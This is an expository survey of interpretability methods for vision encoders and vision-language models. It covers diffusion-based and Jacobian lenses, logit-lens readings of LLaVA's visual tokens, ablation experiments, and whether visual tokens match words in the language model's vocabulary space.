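In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) think that the plain logit lens is too limited for vision because visual representations cover far more than a list of class labels can express. Training many probes would help, but someone would have to decide in advance which features to look for. Takatsuki and colleagues instead decoded the vectors into pictures.

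They could do this because the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 takes CLIP vectors as input. It is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Its CLIP encoder has 48 layers with 16 attention heads each. They first tried an existing method, the Diffusion Lens, which normalises an intermediate state and passes it to the generator. Around layer 30, the pictures began to resemble the input. The method did not work well for single heads, most of which produced similar pictures unrelated to the input.

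Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates one head (or one feed-forward network) as follows:

1. Run the encoder on the picture and on random noise, and store the outputs of every head and feed-forward network.
2. In the noise run, replace the chosen head's output x* with x* + 100(x − x*), where x is its output for the real picture.
3. Keep all later heads and feed-forward networks at their stored noise outputs, so that they can't respond to the change.
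4. Give the encoder's final output to the generator.

Because of the third step, the picture shows a direct contribution in the same sense as in the CLIP decomposition. The factor of 100 makes the head's signal strong enough to visualize. Small factors gave noisy pictures, but results were stable above 10.

Takatsuki and colleagues checked the pictures by removing attention heads one at a time. Heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to matter more to the encoder's output, but removing some of them had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. The relationship was weaker with the Diffusion Lens.

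In a second test, they pasted a flower over ImageNet photographs and asked a vision-language model whether each head's picture clearly showed a flower. Removing the "yes" heads moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. This worked consistently better than removing the same number of "no" heads from the same layers, and nearly as well as choosing heads by their measured effect on the output. This is good evidence that the pictures identify relevant heads, although the study used only eight ImageNet photographs.

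The method has limits. Multiplying a signal by 100 may change what it represents, and the generator may add details of its own. Early layers are hard to visualise, and the researchers leave image tokens to future work, so there is no patch-by-patch map. The method also needs a generator trained to accept the encoder's output. Without one, researchers can study a DINO-type encoder through its attention maps or individual neurons. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) lists both among the common approaches, but neither supplies a word for a patch.

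### The Jacobian lens

A language model attached to the encoder supplies words, but an encoder state is many layers away from the language model's unembedding matrix and may have the wrong number of dimensions for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, which offers a way to bridge this gap, although it was designed for text.

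A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per small change in the j-th number of an earlier state. For layer ℓ, the lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers positions t, the same and later positions t′, and about a thousand text prompts. Averaging is meant to keep the general effect of a direction on what the model may say, and to remove the use that one particular prompt makes of it. The readout is then

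scores = W · Norm(J_ℓ · h)

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Suppose that h is (0, 3), the row for "dog" in W is (1, 0), and the later layers swap the two numbers in h. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 0. Applying the Jacobian first swaps the numbers, so h becomes (3, 0) and the score becomes 3. The Jacobian would also undo a change of sign like the one in Schaffer and colleagues' toy classifier.

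In Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate steps of a calculation or inference more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, tended to show the answer instead of these steps. The Jacobian lens's output was mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form the lens can identify only concepts that have a single vocabulary entry.

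Gurnee and colleagues report no tests on image inputs. The "image of a face" that they describe the model recognising is ASCII art, drawn with typed characters in a text prompt. They mention decoding image patches only as other researchers' work.

### Extending the lens into CLIP

A small experiment in July 2026 fitted a Jacobian lens to each of the 24 layers of the frozen CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, averaging over 144 images. Projecting CLIP's intermediate states without the Jacobian did no better than chance.

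Even with the Jacobian, a signal appeared only after two adjustments: averaging the states of all patches, which discards location information, and subtracting each word's average score across images, because some words scored highly on every image. The right word then began to stand out from about layer 10, including for categories absent from the images used to fit the lens.

The signal may be present even earlier. The lens fitted at layer 22 decoded states from layer 8 almost as well as layer 8's own lens did, which suggests that these layers share a format. But the task was to pick the right word out of 45, which is much easier than picking it out of the language model's 32,000 vocabulary entries. The result is evidence of a faint, image-level signal in one encoder.

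Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, developed the idea further in newer models such as Qwen3-VL. Their version measures how each encoder patch affects the final states at text positions only, since the model produces no output at image positions. They ran into the same problem of uninformative words near the top for every picture. Their solution is to subtract μ, the average state over a set of ordinary photographs, before decoding:

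scores = W · Norm(J_ℓ · (h − μ))

Apart from the normalisation, this is equivalent to subtracting each word's average score over the same photographs, because multiplying by J_ℓ and W is linear. So two separate projects arrived at nearly the same correction. Huang and Wang could also read objects and attributes such as colour and material from single patches, which wasn't possible in the July experiment. Location therefore isn't always lost, though the two projects used different models and fitting data.

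*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also gives evidence that such directions affect a model's output. It applies the lens to patches in the last block of Qwen3-VL's image encoder. Adding an "elephant minus dog" direction to the patches of a dog photograph changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". A rotation fitted on other words had carried the direction over from a text-only language model. This shows that Qwen3-VL's language model responds to the direction when it is added, but not that an ordinary picture of an elephant produces it.

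One weakness of the approach is that a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), which estimates a similar linear map from visual tokens to the answer, reports that the language model can behave like a smoothed step function. The slope is almost zero on the flat parts of a step and very large at the jump, so the slope measured on one image can poorly predict the effect of a larger change. Averaging over images reduces the noise but doesn't make the model linear.

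It is also debatable whether the decoded words should be attributed to the encoder or to the language model. A high score for "dog" at CLIP's layer 10 means the state points in a direction that, on average, makes the attached language model more likely to output "dog". CLIP alone has no such vocabulary, and the same encoder could give different readings with another language model. Relying on an attached model also allows the lens to work on encoders trained without text, because it needs only a differentiable path from the encoder to some vocabulary. In principle, attaching a DINO-type encoder to a language model would provide that path, and researchers have already read DINOv2's features from inside a language model.

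## What do visual tokens decode to inside LLaVA, and at which layer?

The plain logit lens works inside LLaVA's language model without a class head, caption list or Jacobian. Neo and colleagues applied it to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5. They also ran two experiments without decoding to find which visual tokens hold the information about an object and at which layers the model uses those tokens to answer.

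### Which tokens hold the object?

A word decoded from the visual tokens covering a dog matters more if LLaVA needs those tokens to recognise the dog. Earlier work had raised some doubt about this by finding that image transformers, including a version of CLIP, seem to store information about the whole image in a few background tokens with unusually high norms. If LLaVA relied mainly on these high-norm tokens, it could name the dog without using the tokens that cover it.

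Neo and colleagues tested this on photographs from COCO, a dataset in which annotators have outlined everyday objects. They selected pictures with fewer than four annotated objects, including a small one (1,000 to 2,000 square pixels) that was the only one of its type. Models sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so the researchers also made a copy of each picture with noise over the small object. They kept the 4,318 pictures for which the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy.

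They then replaced some of the 576 visual tokens with an average visual token, computed from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They did this at the adapter's output, before the first layer of the language model. They measured how often the model lost an object that it had identified before the replacement, using three tasks:

- The model describes the image, and the description either contains the object's name or doesn't.
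- The model answers a yes/no question such as "Is there a dog in this image?"
- The model answers an open question such as "What is on the bed?", with "It is a" already filled in as the start of the answer. This task used a separate set of 100 hand-picked images.

The table shows the percentage of correct identifications lost. "Gradient-chosen" tokens are those most important for the answer "Yes" according to integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. LLaVA-Phi is a related model with a different language model. The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5.

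| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5: description | LLaVA-1.5: yes/no | LLaVA-1.5: open question | LLaVA-Phi: description | LLaVA-Phi: yes/no | LLaVA-Phi: open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
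| High-norm (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Gradient-chosen (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 26.6 | 56.6 |
| Gradient-chosen (250) | 76.9 | 69.2 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 98.1 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random (250) | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |

Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours did more damage than replacing a slightly larger number of gradient-chosen tokens, and far more than replacing random ones. When only the object's own tokens are replaced, the loss in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions falls from 72% to 33%, so the patches around an object must also hold information about it. This fits with how CLIP mixes information across patches.

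The information also seems redundant. Replacing 250 random tokens, over 40% of the picture, never changed LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers. A random choice usually leaves more than half of the object's tokens in place, and these were apparently enough.

High-norm tokens made almost no difference, which is good evidence that LLaVA does not identify small objects through them. The evidence is weaker for questions about the whole scene, because the filter had removed every picture in which the object could be guessed from its surroundings.

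The LLaVA-1.5 figures probably come from far fewer than 4,318 pictures. Its percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 (71.79% is 28/39), except those for random tokens, which are multiples of 1/41. With 39 pictures, the difference between 71.8% and 48.7% is only nine pictures. The LLaVA-Phi percentages fit much larger samples, of 1,140 descriptions and 488 yes/no answers, so its evidence is firmer. In LLaVA-Phi, the object and its neighbours beat the gradient-chosen tokens by 83% to 61% on descriptions and by 86% to 27% on yes/no questions.

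### Object names in the later layers

The replacement experiment shows that the visual tokens over an object already hold information about it when they enter the language model, but not whether this information resembles a word. To test that, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 other COCO pictures, each with an object of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, or roughly half the picture's width and a third of its height. At each layer, they counted how many of the object's positions had the correct class word ranked first.

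In the best layer for each picture, 23.7% of the object's positions gave the correct word on average. The best layer was on average number 25.7 out of 33. (The count of 33 presumably includes the input to the 32 layers.)

The 23.7% somewhat overstates the share of positions that would decode correctly in a new picture, because Neo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each picture, which requires knowing the right answer. Suppose one picture has 30% correct positions at layer 22 and 10% at layer 28, and another has the reverse. Choosing the best layer for each gives an average of 30%, but using either layer for both gives only 20%.

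In another respect the figure is strict, because it counts a patch only when the class word ranks first. A patch on a dog's ear is a miss if it decodes to "ear", or if "dog" ranks second. Random guessing among 32,000 vocabulary entries would almost never put the right word first, so even a rate well below a quarter would be a real effect.

The objects in this test were also at least ten times larger than those in the replacement experiment, so the share of positions that decode to the object's name may be different for small objects.

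Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *Reading Images Like Texts*) also found a late peak, with meaningful words most common at layer 25 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Neo and colleagues also saw a late peak in the newer Qwen2-VL, though with far fewer correct positions.

LLaVA may also recognise objects at layers other than 25. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) looked for object information without using the vocabulary. They fed LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models 740 COCO pictures with no text, and applied independent component analysis to the visual tokens at each layer. This method finds a set of directions such that the tokens' scores on each direction are as statistically independent as possible of their scores on the others. Unlike a trained probe, it uses no labels. They called a direction object-selective if more than half of its 100 highest-scoring tokens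 lay on the same category of object, such as zebras or broccoli.

In LLaVA, these directions were common in the early layers, became rarer in the middle and then increased again. Kitano and colleagues suggest that object information may spread over several directions in the middle layers and become more explicit again near the output. Simple directions separate object categories many layers before the unembedding matrix reliably gives their names. The logit lens therefore shows when a state comes to resemble an output word, which can be much later than when the information arrives.

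### Fragments, foreign words and stray numbers

The decoded words are often more specific than the class names that Neo and colleagues counted. Over a patterned sweater, some positions gave "swe", and others gave "diam" and "cross", which describe the pattern. In a picture of a child in a go-kart, positions on the face gave "look" and "gaz" rather than the expected "face". The lens returns single vocabulary entries, which can be word fragments, so Neo and colleagues guessed that "diam" meant "diamond" and "gaz" meant "gaze". They took the examples from various middle and late layers, so the examples show what the lens can produce but not what a typical position gives at a fixed layer.

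Some of the decoded words weren't English. A picture of a switch gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean at intermediate layers. This surprised Neo and colleagues, because earlier work had found that the intermediate states of Llama models, on which Vicuna is based, often decode to English even when the input text is in another language.

Visual tokens sometimes decoded to numbers unexpectedly. In a picture of several apples, for example, background tokens decoded to number words that might have been counts of the apples. When the researchers replaced those tokens with the average token, LLaVA's description stayed the same, and the same positions still decoded to numbers. They suggest the numbers may be an artefact of the language model's processing.

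The numbers persisted after the replacement, when those positions no longer held anything from their own patches, so they must have come from somewhere else. The language model could have gathered a count from earlier visual tokens, which the causal mask allows, or it could tend to produce number words at such positions whatever the picture shows. Repeating the test with two, four and eight apples would help to distinguish these explanations.

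### When the answer draws on the object

In their last experiment, Neo and colleagues blocked attention to find out at which layers information moves from the object to the answer. For about ten layers at a time, they added −∞ entries to the attention mask so that the final position of the prompt, where LLaVA produces its answer, could not attend to certain visual tokens. They tested this on the 100 open questions. In the table, 1.00 means blocking had no effect, and 0.00 would mean every answer became wrong.

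| Tokens hidden from the final position | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the object and adjacent tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

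Hiding the object had no effect in the early layers and did the most damage in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. Hiding the rest of the picture mattered mainly in layers 1 to 10. It had no effect in layers 5 to 14, so the damage probably comes from the first four layers, where the researchers think the model takes in the broader context.

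The direct route doesn't account for all of the performance, though. With the object and its neighbours hidden from the final position at every layer, performance was still 0.67. The images did contain the objects, so the information could have reached the final position through an indirect path that the experiment did not block. For instance, the words of the question come after the image and can attend to the object, and the final position can then attend to those words.

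Neo and colleagues also tested a different route, in which the model first summarises the picture in the last row of visual tokens. Earlier work on another question-answering task had suggested that models like LLaVA do this. But when Neo and colleagues stopped that row from attending to any other visual tokens, performance stayed at 1.00 for every range of layers. LLaVA doesn't seem to need such a summary, at least for naming objects. Results on LLaVA-Phi were similar for both routes.

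The timing doesn't quite match the lens readings, because the most damaging range, layers 15 to 24, ends just before the average layer at which object names are easiest to read. Some transfer continues in later layers, but much of it seems to happen earlier, when fewer positions decode to the object's name. Perhaps the final position can use the object information before it takes the form of an output word.

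### Colour, shape and other attributes

Neo and colleagues measured only object names. The evidence on attributes in LLaVA is more limited, and most of the layer-by-layer numbers for them come from newer models. In one example from Veikherman and colleagues, the visual tokens covering a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward.

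In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured the depth at which several properties can first be decoded. For each object, they looked for the first layer at which the right word was among the top ten at any of the object's visual tokens, and expressed it as a percentage of the model's depth. Object names came from COCO photographs. Shapes and colours came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids such as red cubes. Mixed attributes (such as "green" and "tall" for a tree) and relations (such as "hold" for a man holding a pole) came from the annotated photographs of Visual Genome.

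The table gives the average depth with the logit lens and, in brackets, the depth with a readout that Banayeeanzade and colleagues propose.

| Model | Object name | Shape | Colour | Mixed attributes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41% (14%) | 63% (13%) | 81% (18%) | 78% (40%) | 78% (68%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% (9%) | 63% (18%) | 67% (16%) | 72% (28%) | 82% (53%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45% (15%) | 58% (24%) | 65% (13%) | 65% (35%) | 84% (69%) |
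| InternVL3.5-8B | 27% (10%) | 72% (37%) | 71% (10%) | 52% (30%) | 54% (53%) |
| Show-o2-7B | 61% (5%) | 70% (13%) | 72% (9%) | 73% (14%) | 81% (40%) |

In all five models, object names become readable before every other property with both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Colour becomes readable surprisingly late for such a simple property, at 65% to 81% of the depth.

A word that never reaches the top ten counts as 100% in these percentages, so a high average can mean that words become readable late or that many never do. For example, if half the colours became readable at 60% of the depth and the other half never did, the average would be 80%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the logit lens had the right colour in the top ten in only 15% of cases, averaged over the layers, compared with 39% for object names. The average depth for colours is therefore probably high partly because some colours never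 reach the top ten.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Each task used only 50 samples, and the names come from photographs while the colours come from artificial scenes. A large object has more visual tokens and therefore more chances to produce the right word. The instruction came before the image, so it could affect the visual tokens. For CLEVR, the instruction was to describe "the shape and color of the objects", which should have helped the colour readings if it had any effect.

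The figures in brackets suggest that colour information is there much earlier. The new readout, iLens, takes one visual token's hidden state and runs it through all the remaining layers, but lets it attend only to itself. Each layer updates the state in two steps:

1. state after attention = state + w · (attention output from this position alone)
2. new state = state after attention + w · (feed-forward output)

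The weight w is 1 through the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls steadily to 0.01 at the last layer, because the last layers tend to shift a state towards the next word of the text. The unembedding matrix then scores the result as usual. If w were 0 at every layer, iLens would leave the state unchanged and be identical to the logit lens.

With this readout, colours appear at 9% to 18% of the depth, close to object names and in two models slightly before them. Relations still come last. The order "object first, colour much later" therefore results partly from using the logit lens. An early state can contain enough information to work out that a cube is red before the logit lens decodes it as the word "red".

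iLens is sensitive because it applies many of the model's own layers, but those layers may also add conclusions that the early state didn't contain in any simple form. For example, a state that held only "long, curved and ripe" might come out as "banana". Blocking attention keeps out information from other positions after the chosen layer, but it can't separate what the state held from what the later layers inferred. Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis that early visual concepts exist in a form unlike words. They didn't test LLaVA, so the depths they report can't be applied to it directly.

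### Attributes first inside the encoder?

Li and colleagues did study LLaVA-1.5, and they report the opposite order, with attributes before objects. However, their order is across the layers of the image encoder, not those of the language model. They cut off CLIP after a given layer, sent that layer's patch tokens through the adapter into the language model, and applied the logit lens at the language model's layer 25.

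When only the first few encoder layers were used, most positions decoded to punctuation, spaces or other meaningless entries. In 50 pictures from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, words for attributes and local features such as "yellow" and "fur" became more frequent from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15 of 24. They then dropped suddenly, and object names such as "bear" replaced them. Li and colleagues describe this as attribute recognition followed by "semantic disambiguation", in which the encoder identifies which object the fur belongs to. They also answered yes/no questions about whether an object was in a picture by checking for its name among the decoded words. Accuracy stayed around 50% or below until about encoder layer 12, then began to rise.

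The adapter was trained on CLIP's output, not its intermediate layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a new adapter for each layer would be more rigorous. They argue that the existing one should still work, because the final state is a sum that includes what the earlier layers added. This makes their method reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it works, since an early state lacks what the later layers add. Meaningless words decoded from the first few layers might reflect the adapter's limits more than the encoder's.

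The disappearance of attribute words is also weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder discards attributes, because Li and colleagues kept only the top word at each position. If "bear" overtakes "fur", "fur" drops out of the count even if its score hasn't changed. Tracking the rank of "fur" through the layers would show whether the encoder discards the attribute or just adds the object.

Krojer and colleagues found a milder decline in attribute words inside the language model. They compared visual tokens with contextual embeddings, the hidden states of words in a large collection of captions, and sorted the closest words by type. Across nine models they built from separate encoders and language models, colour words made up 5% to 6% of the matches in early layers and about 3% in late ones. Shape and texture words stayed below 1% throughout, while nouns made up nearly half. These counts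 don't measure whether the colour was right, but they are consistent with iLens's finding that colour is present early in the language model. They also suggest that the logit lens is a poor tool for finding it there.

Material has received the least attention. None of these studies reports separate layer-by-layer figures for it. The closest evidence is the tiny share of texture words that Krojer and colleagues found.

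A colour word may also describe the background instead of the object. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a test with 70 pictures in which a single object or character fits exactly inside one patch. The models had to name the object, its colour and the number of items from that patch. Colour accuracy fell sharply when the object and the background had different colours, and the wrong answers tended to give the background's colour. The test used the models' answers, not lens readings, but it gives a reason to be careful with colour words near an object's edge. For example, "green" on a patch that contains part of a white dog might refer to the lawn.

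### Counts and positions

A count belongs to a group of objects, so it isn't obvious which visual token should decode to "three". Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced counts through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 language-model layers. They made 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of black dots, such as three and five. They then ran the model on one picture while copying in hidden states from the other, and checked whether its answer changed to the other picture's count.

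Before layer 15, copying the states of all the visual tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, and copying the state at the last position of the prompt began to change the answer instead, with the effect peaking at layer 23. In logit lens readings at that position, the correct number entered the top ten between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28.

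The number becomes readable in the late layers, at the position where the model is about to output it. Copying every visual token from a picture of five dots brings over five separate dots, which the language model could count afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show that any visual token holds the number "five" in the earlier layers. As with object names in LLaVA, information seems to pass from the image to the answer in the middle layers, although the two studies used different models and methods.

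Position is even harder to find with a vocabulary readout. No single word means "third row, seventeenth column", and the readout ranks even a word like "left" against the name of whatever is in the patch. Kitano and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same independent components they had used for objects. They called a direction position-selective if its 100 highest-scoring tokens clustered within an area about the size of one visual token.

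LLaVA had relatively few such directions, and their number changed little from layer to layer, while in Qwen3-VL-8B the number grew in deeper layers. Kitano and colleagues point out that LLaVA may hold position in a more spread-out form that their criterion misses. LLaVA does receive position information, because when Li and colleagues plotted the position vectors that its encoder adds to patches, the vectors fell into distinct rows and columns. Kitano and colleagues also found directions for colour, such as one that responded to black regions, but they give these only as examples and don't measure them by layer.

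### Evidence from trained probes

Researchers have also used trained probes to look for attributes. Probes can adapt to each layer, whereas the layer depths reported above depend on the model's own output vocabulary, so the two kinds of results should be kept separate.

Probes tend to recover object counts at almost every point in a model. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes identified the number of objects with 100% accuracy at every layer of a very small model with two encoder layers and two language-model layers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes trained on 800 generated examples could recover exact counts for each colour, even at the language model's input, after a merging step had reduced the image from 676 to 169 tokens per view. Probes trained on only about 80 examples had scored low,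 and the paper warns that such low scores can't establish that the information is missing.

Che and colleagues distrust this kind of success, noting that on simple synthetic pictures a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on counts before the language model has processed anything. Five black dots on white contain more black than three, so a probe could learn to predict the count from the amount of black, without any representation of number. High accuracy at every layer therefore shows that some difference between the pictures correlates with the count, but it doesn't show at which layer the model works the count out.

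Colour has a similar problem. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes linear probes that predict an object's typical colour from greyscale pictures. The signal is related to the object's identity but not completely determined by it. Training an encoder as part of a vision-language model can weaken the signal in the encoder, but it can reappear after the adapter or inside the language model. If a similar signal can reach the vocabulary, "yellow" decoded over a banana could come from what the model has learned about bananas rather than from the pixels. Either source could produce "yellow" for an ordinary banana, so a test of colour readings needs objects in unusual colours or shapes with no typical colour, such as the solids in CLEVR.

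## Do visual tokens live in the language model's vocabulary space?

In LLaVA's early layers, the logit lens finds few correct words, although other methods find object information in the same layers. The visual tokens may be unlike language at that depth, or they may resemble language but not the fixed word vectors that the lens compares them with. Vocabulary space contains only the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to vocabulary entries, whereas a language model computes a new vector for a word each time it appears in a sentence.

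Researchers have given three answers:

- Visual tokens stay outside language. They have no readable nearest word, and image and text vectors occupy separate regions.
- Visual tokens start outside vocabulary space and move into it with depth.
- Visual tokens resemble words in the context of a sentence, even in early layers, more than they resemble dictionary entries.

The evidence favours the view that visual tokens correspond to words in context, at least in models trained on captions. But the share of tokens that match a word depends heavily on how strict the criterion for a match is.

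### Looking up the nearest word

The simplest test takes a visual token v and compares it with e, the input vector that the language model stores for each vocabulary entry:

similarity = v · e / (‖v‖ ‖e‖)

To read a visual token, this method computes the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the input embedding of each vocabulary entry, then takes the entries with the highest similarity. Unlike the logit lens, it uses the input embeddings instead of the unembedding matrix, and the lengths of the vectors have no effect.

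There was some reason to expect that the words nearest to visual tokens would be meaningless. Adapter outputs resemble soft prompts, which are input vectors that developers train directly to make a frozen language model do a task. Training can settle on any vectors that work, whether or not they lie near a word, and the words nearest to a soft prompt are at best general terms loosely related to the task. Krojer and colleagues note that earlier studies suggested visual tokens entering the language model rarely have a meaningful nearest word either. They write that they accepted this view for the first months of their project and were surprised when they checked it on natural pictures.

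The result depended on the language model. With OLMo, 34% to 62% of visual tokens had a related word among their five nearest words, from the input onward. With Llama 3, 20% to 50% did, and with Qwen2, fewer than 20% did, although all three language models used the same image encoders.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports much lower figures for the same kind of readout. It tests only tokens inside an object's annotated box, and a token passes only if the readout returns the annotated label. About 2% passed at the input and about 10% after layer 7. The two studies use different models, but the stricter criterion probably matters more. For example, a token over a dog's ear that gives "furry" would fail here, though it would pass the looser test.

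The same paper also shows that visual tokens are not all alike. It sorts LLaVA's tokens into three groups:

- "Sink" tokens, which include CLIP's high-norm tokens, are almost identical for every picture. The nearest entries to two clusters of them are the fragments "igh" and "jav".
- "Dead" tokens, about 30% of the total, also barely change between pictures, and they receive little attention.
- "Alive" tokens, about 60%, lie closer to the text vectors and carry the information about the particular picture.

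Removing the dead tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Many of the tokens without a readable word therefore seem to contribute little to the model's performance.

Even a readable nearest word is not a substitute for the visual token, because the language model's early layers respond differently to the two. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced visual tokens with the most similar text vectors and found that early layers then attended more to those positions. They attribute this to text tokens carrying less meaning than visual tokens when they enter the model.

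### The modality gap

Image and text vectors often occupy separate regions of their shared space, a pattern called the modality gap. Each group forms a narrow cone, meaning its vectors all point in roughly the same direction.

A gap of this kind doesn't rule out a match with words. Suppose that every text vector has 10 as its first number, every image vector has 10 as its second, and the third number is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat:

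| Item | Vector | Similarity to the dog picture |
|---|---|---|
| Dog picture | (0, 10, 1) | 1.00 |
| Cat picture | (0, 10, −1) | 0.98 |
| The word "dog" | (10, 0, 1) | 0.01 |
| The word "cat" | (10, 0, −1) | −0.01 |

The dog picture is far closer to the cat picture than to any word, but its nearest word is still "dog". If we subtract the average image vector from the images and the average text vector from the words, only the third number remains, and the similarity between the dog picture and "dog" rises to 1. A method that doesn't subtract these averages can therefore miss a match or find only a weak one.

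*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) plots image and text states from each layer together. In models that place visual tokens in the input alongside the text, the image and text states form two separate cones in the middle layers and gradually merge by the final layers. In two designs that feed image information into the language model layer by layer, the two groups stay apart throughout. The plots keep only the three directions along which the states vary most, so they show roughly where the two groups lie, but not whether an image patch showing a dog matches the word "dog".

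### Moving towards words with depth

The merging cones fit the view that the language model gradually turns visual tokens into something like words. An early experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues, described in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), also fits this view. They connected an image encoder to a frozen, text-only transformer through one linear layer. Neurons deeper in the model, rather than the early layers, turned the visual information into text, and these neurons had a causal effect on the captions.

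*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes more generally that a language model maps different kinds of input, such as Chinese text, program code and pictures, into one shared space in its middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. This space is partly readable through the logit lens in the model's main training language, usually English.

The experiments on images used LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, which was trained on text and images together. For 1,000 COCO images, an image's hidden states were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of another image's caption. In LLaVA, the logit lens also assigned a higher probability to the label of the object a patch covered than to a random label. In Chameleon, this happened at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

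Wu and colleagues also gave LLaVA pictures that were entirely red, green, blue or black. At the best layers, the correct colour word ranked first for slightly more than 20% of the patches. That is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but nearly 80% of the patches decoded to something else. The prompt included a question about the colour before the image, which could have made colour words more likely in general but gave no information about which colour was correct.

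Their strongest evidence is an intervention in Chameleon. In pictures with two colours, they replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with a vector built by subtracting the old colour word's unembedding row from the new one's. To succeed, the model had to name both the new colour and the untouched one, which rules out a general bias towards the inserted word. At the best layers it did so in more than 80% of 48 cases. So the model can use word directions at image positions, even though its own hidden states there rarely decode to the right label. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary pictures produce those directions.

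Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for the depth of the change without using the unembedding matrix, because they consider the logit lens blind to early layers. They connected CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2b through a linear adapter and trained only the adapter. Because the language model stayed the same, they could apply sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text states at each layer. They measured three things:

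1. How accurately the autoencoder could rebuild each visual token from its text features.
2. What fraction of the features it needed, since ordinary text activates only a few.
3. Whether the description of any of the three strongest features matched something in the picture, as judged by GPT-4o.

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers and fully mapped onto them by that point. This test improves on the logit lens by using a separate set of features for each layer. But it still compares a visual token only with text from the same layer.

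### Comparing patches with words in context

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, drops that restriction. It compares visual tokens with contextual embeddings, the hidden states of words inside sentences, and a token from one layer can match text from any other. The method has four steps:

1. Run about three million short picture descriptions from Visual Genome through the language model, as text only.
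2. Save the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry.
3. Run the vision-language model on a picture and take a visual token's hidden state at any layer.
4. Compute its cosine similarity to every saved state and return the five closest, each with the phrase it came from.

A patch of a clock tower, for instance, matched "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". In 50 examples with an interpretable top match, Krojer and colleagues judged that the words before the match improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%. ContextualLens, an earlier hallucination detector, also used contextual embeddings, but only those of the model's own answer.

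For a controlled test, Krojer and colleagues paired each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B). In all nine pairings, they trained only the adapter, on detailed captions, so the frozen language model never adapted to images. They later added six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

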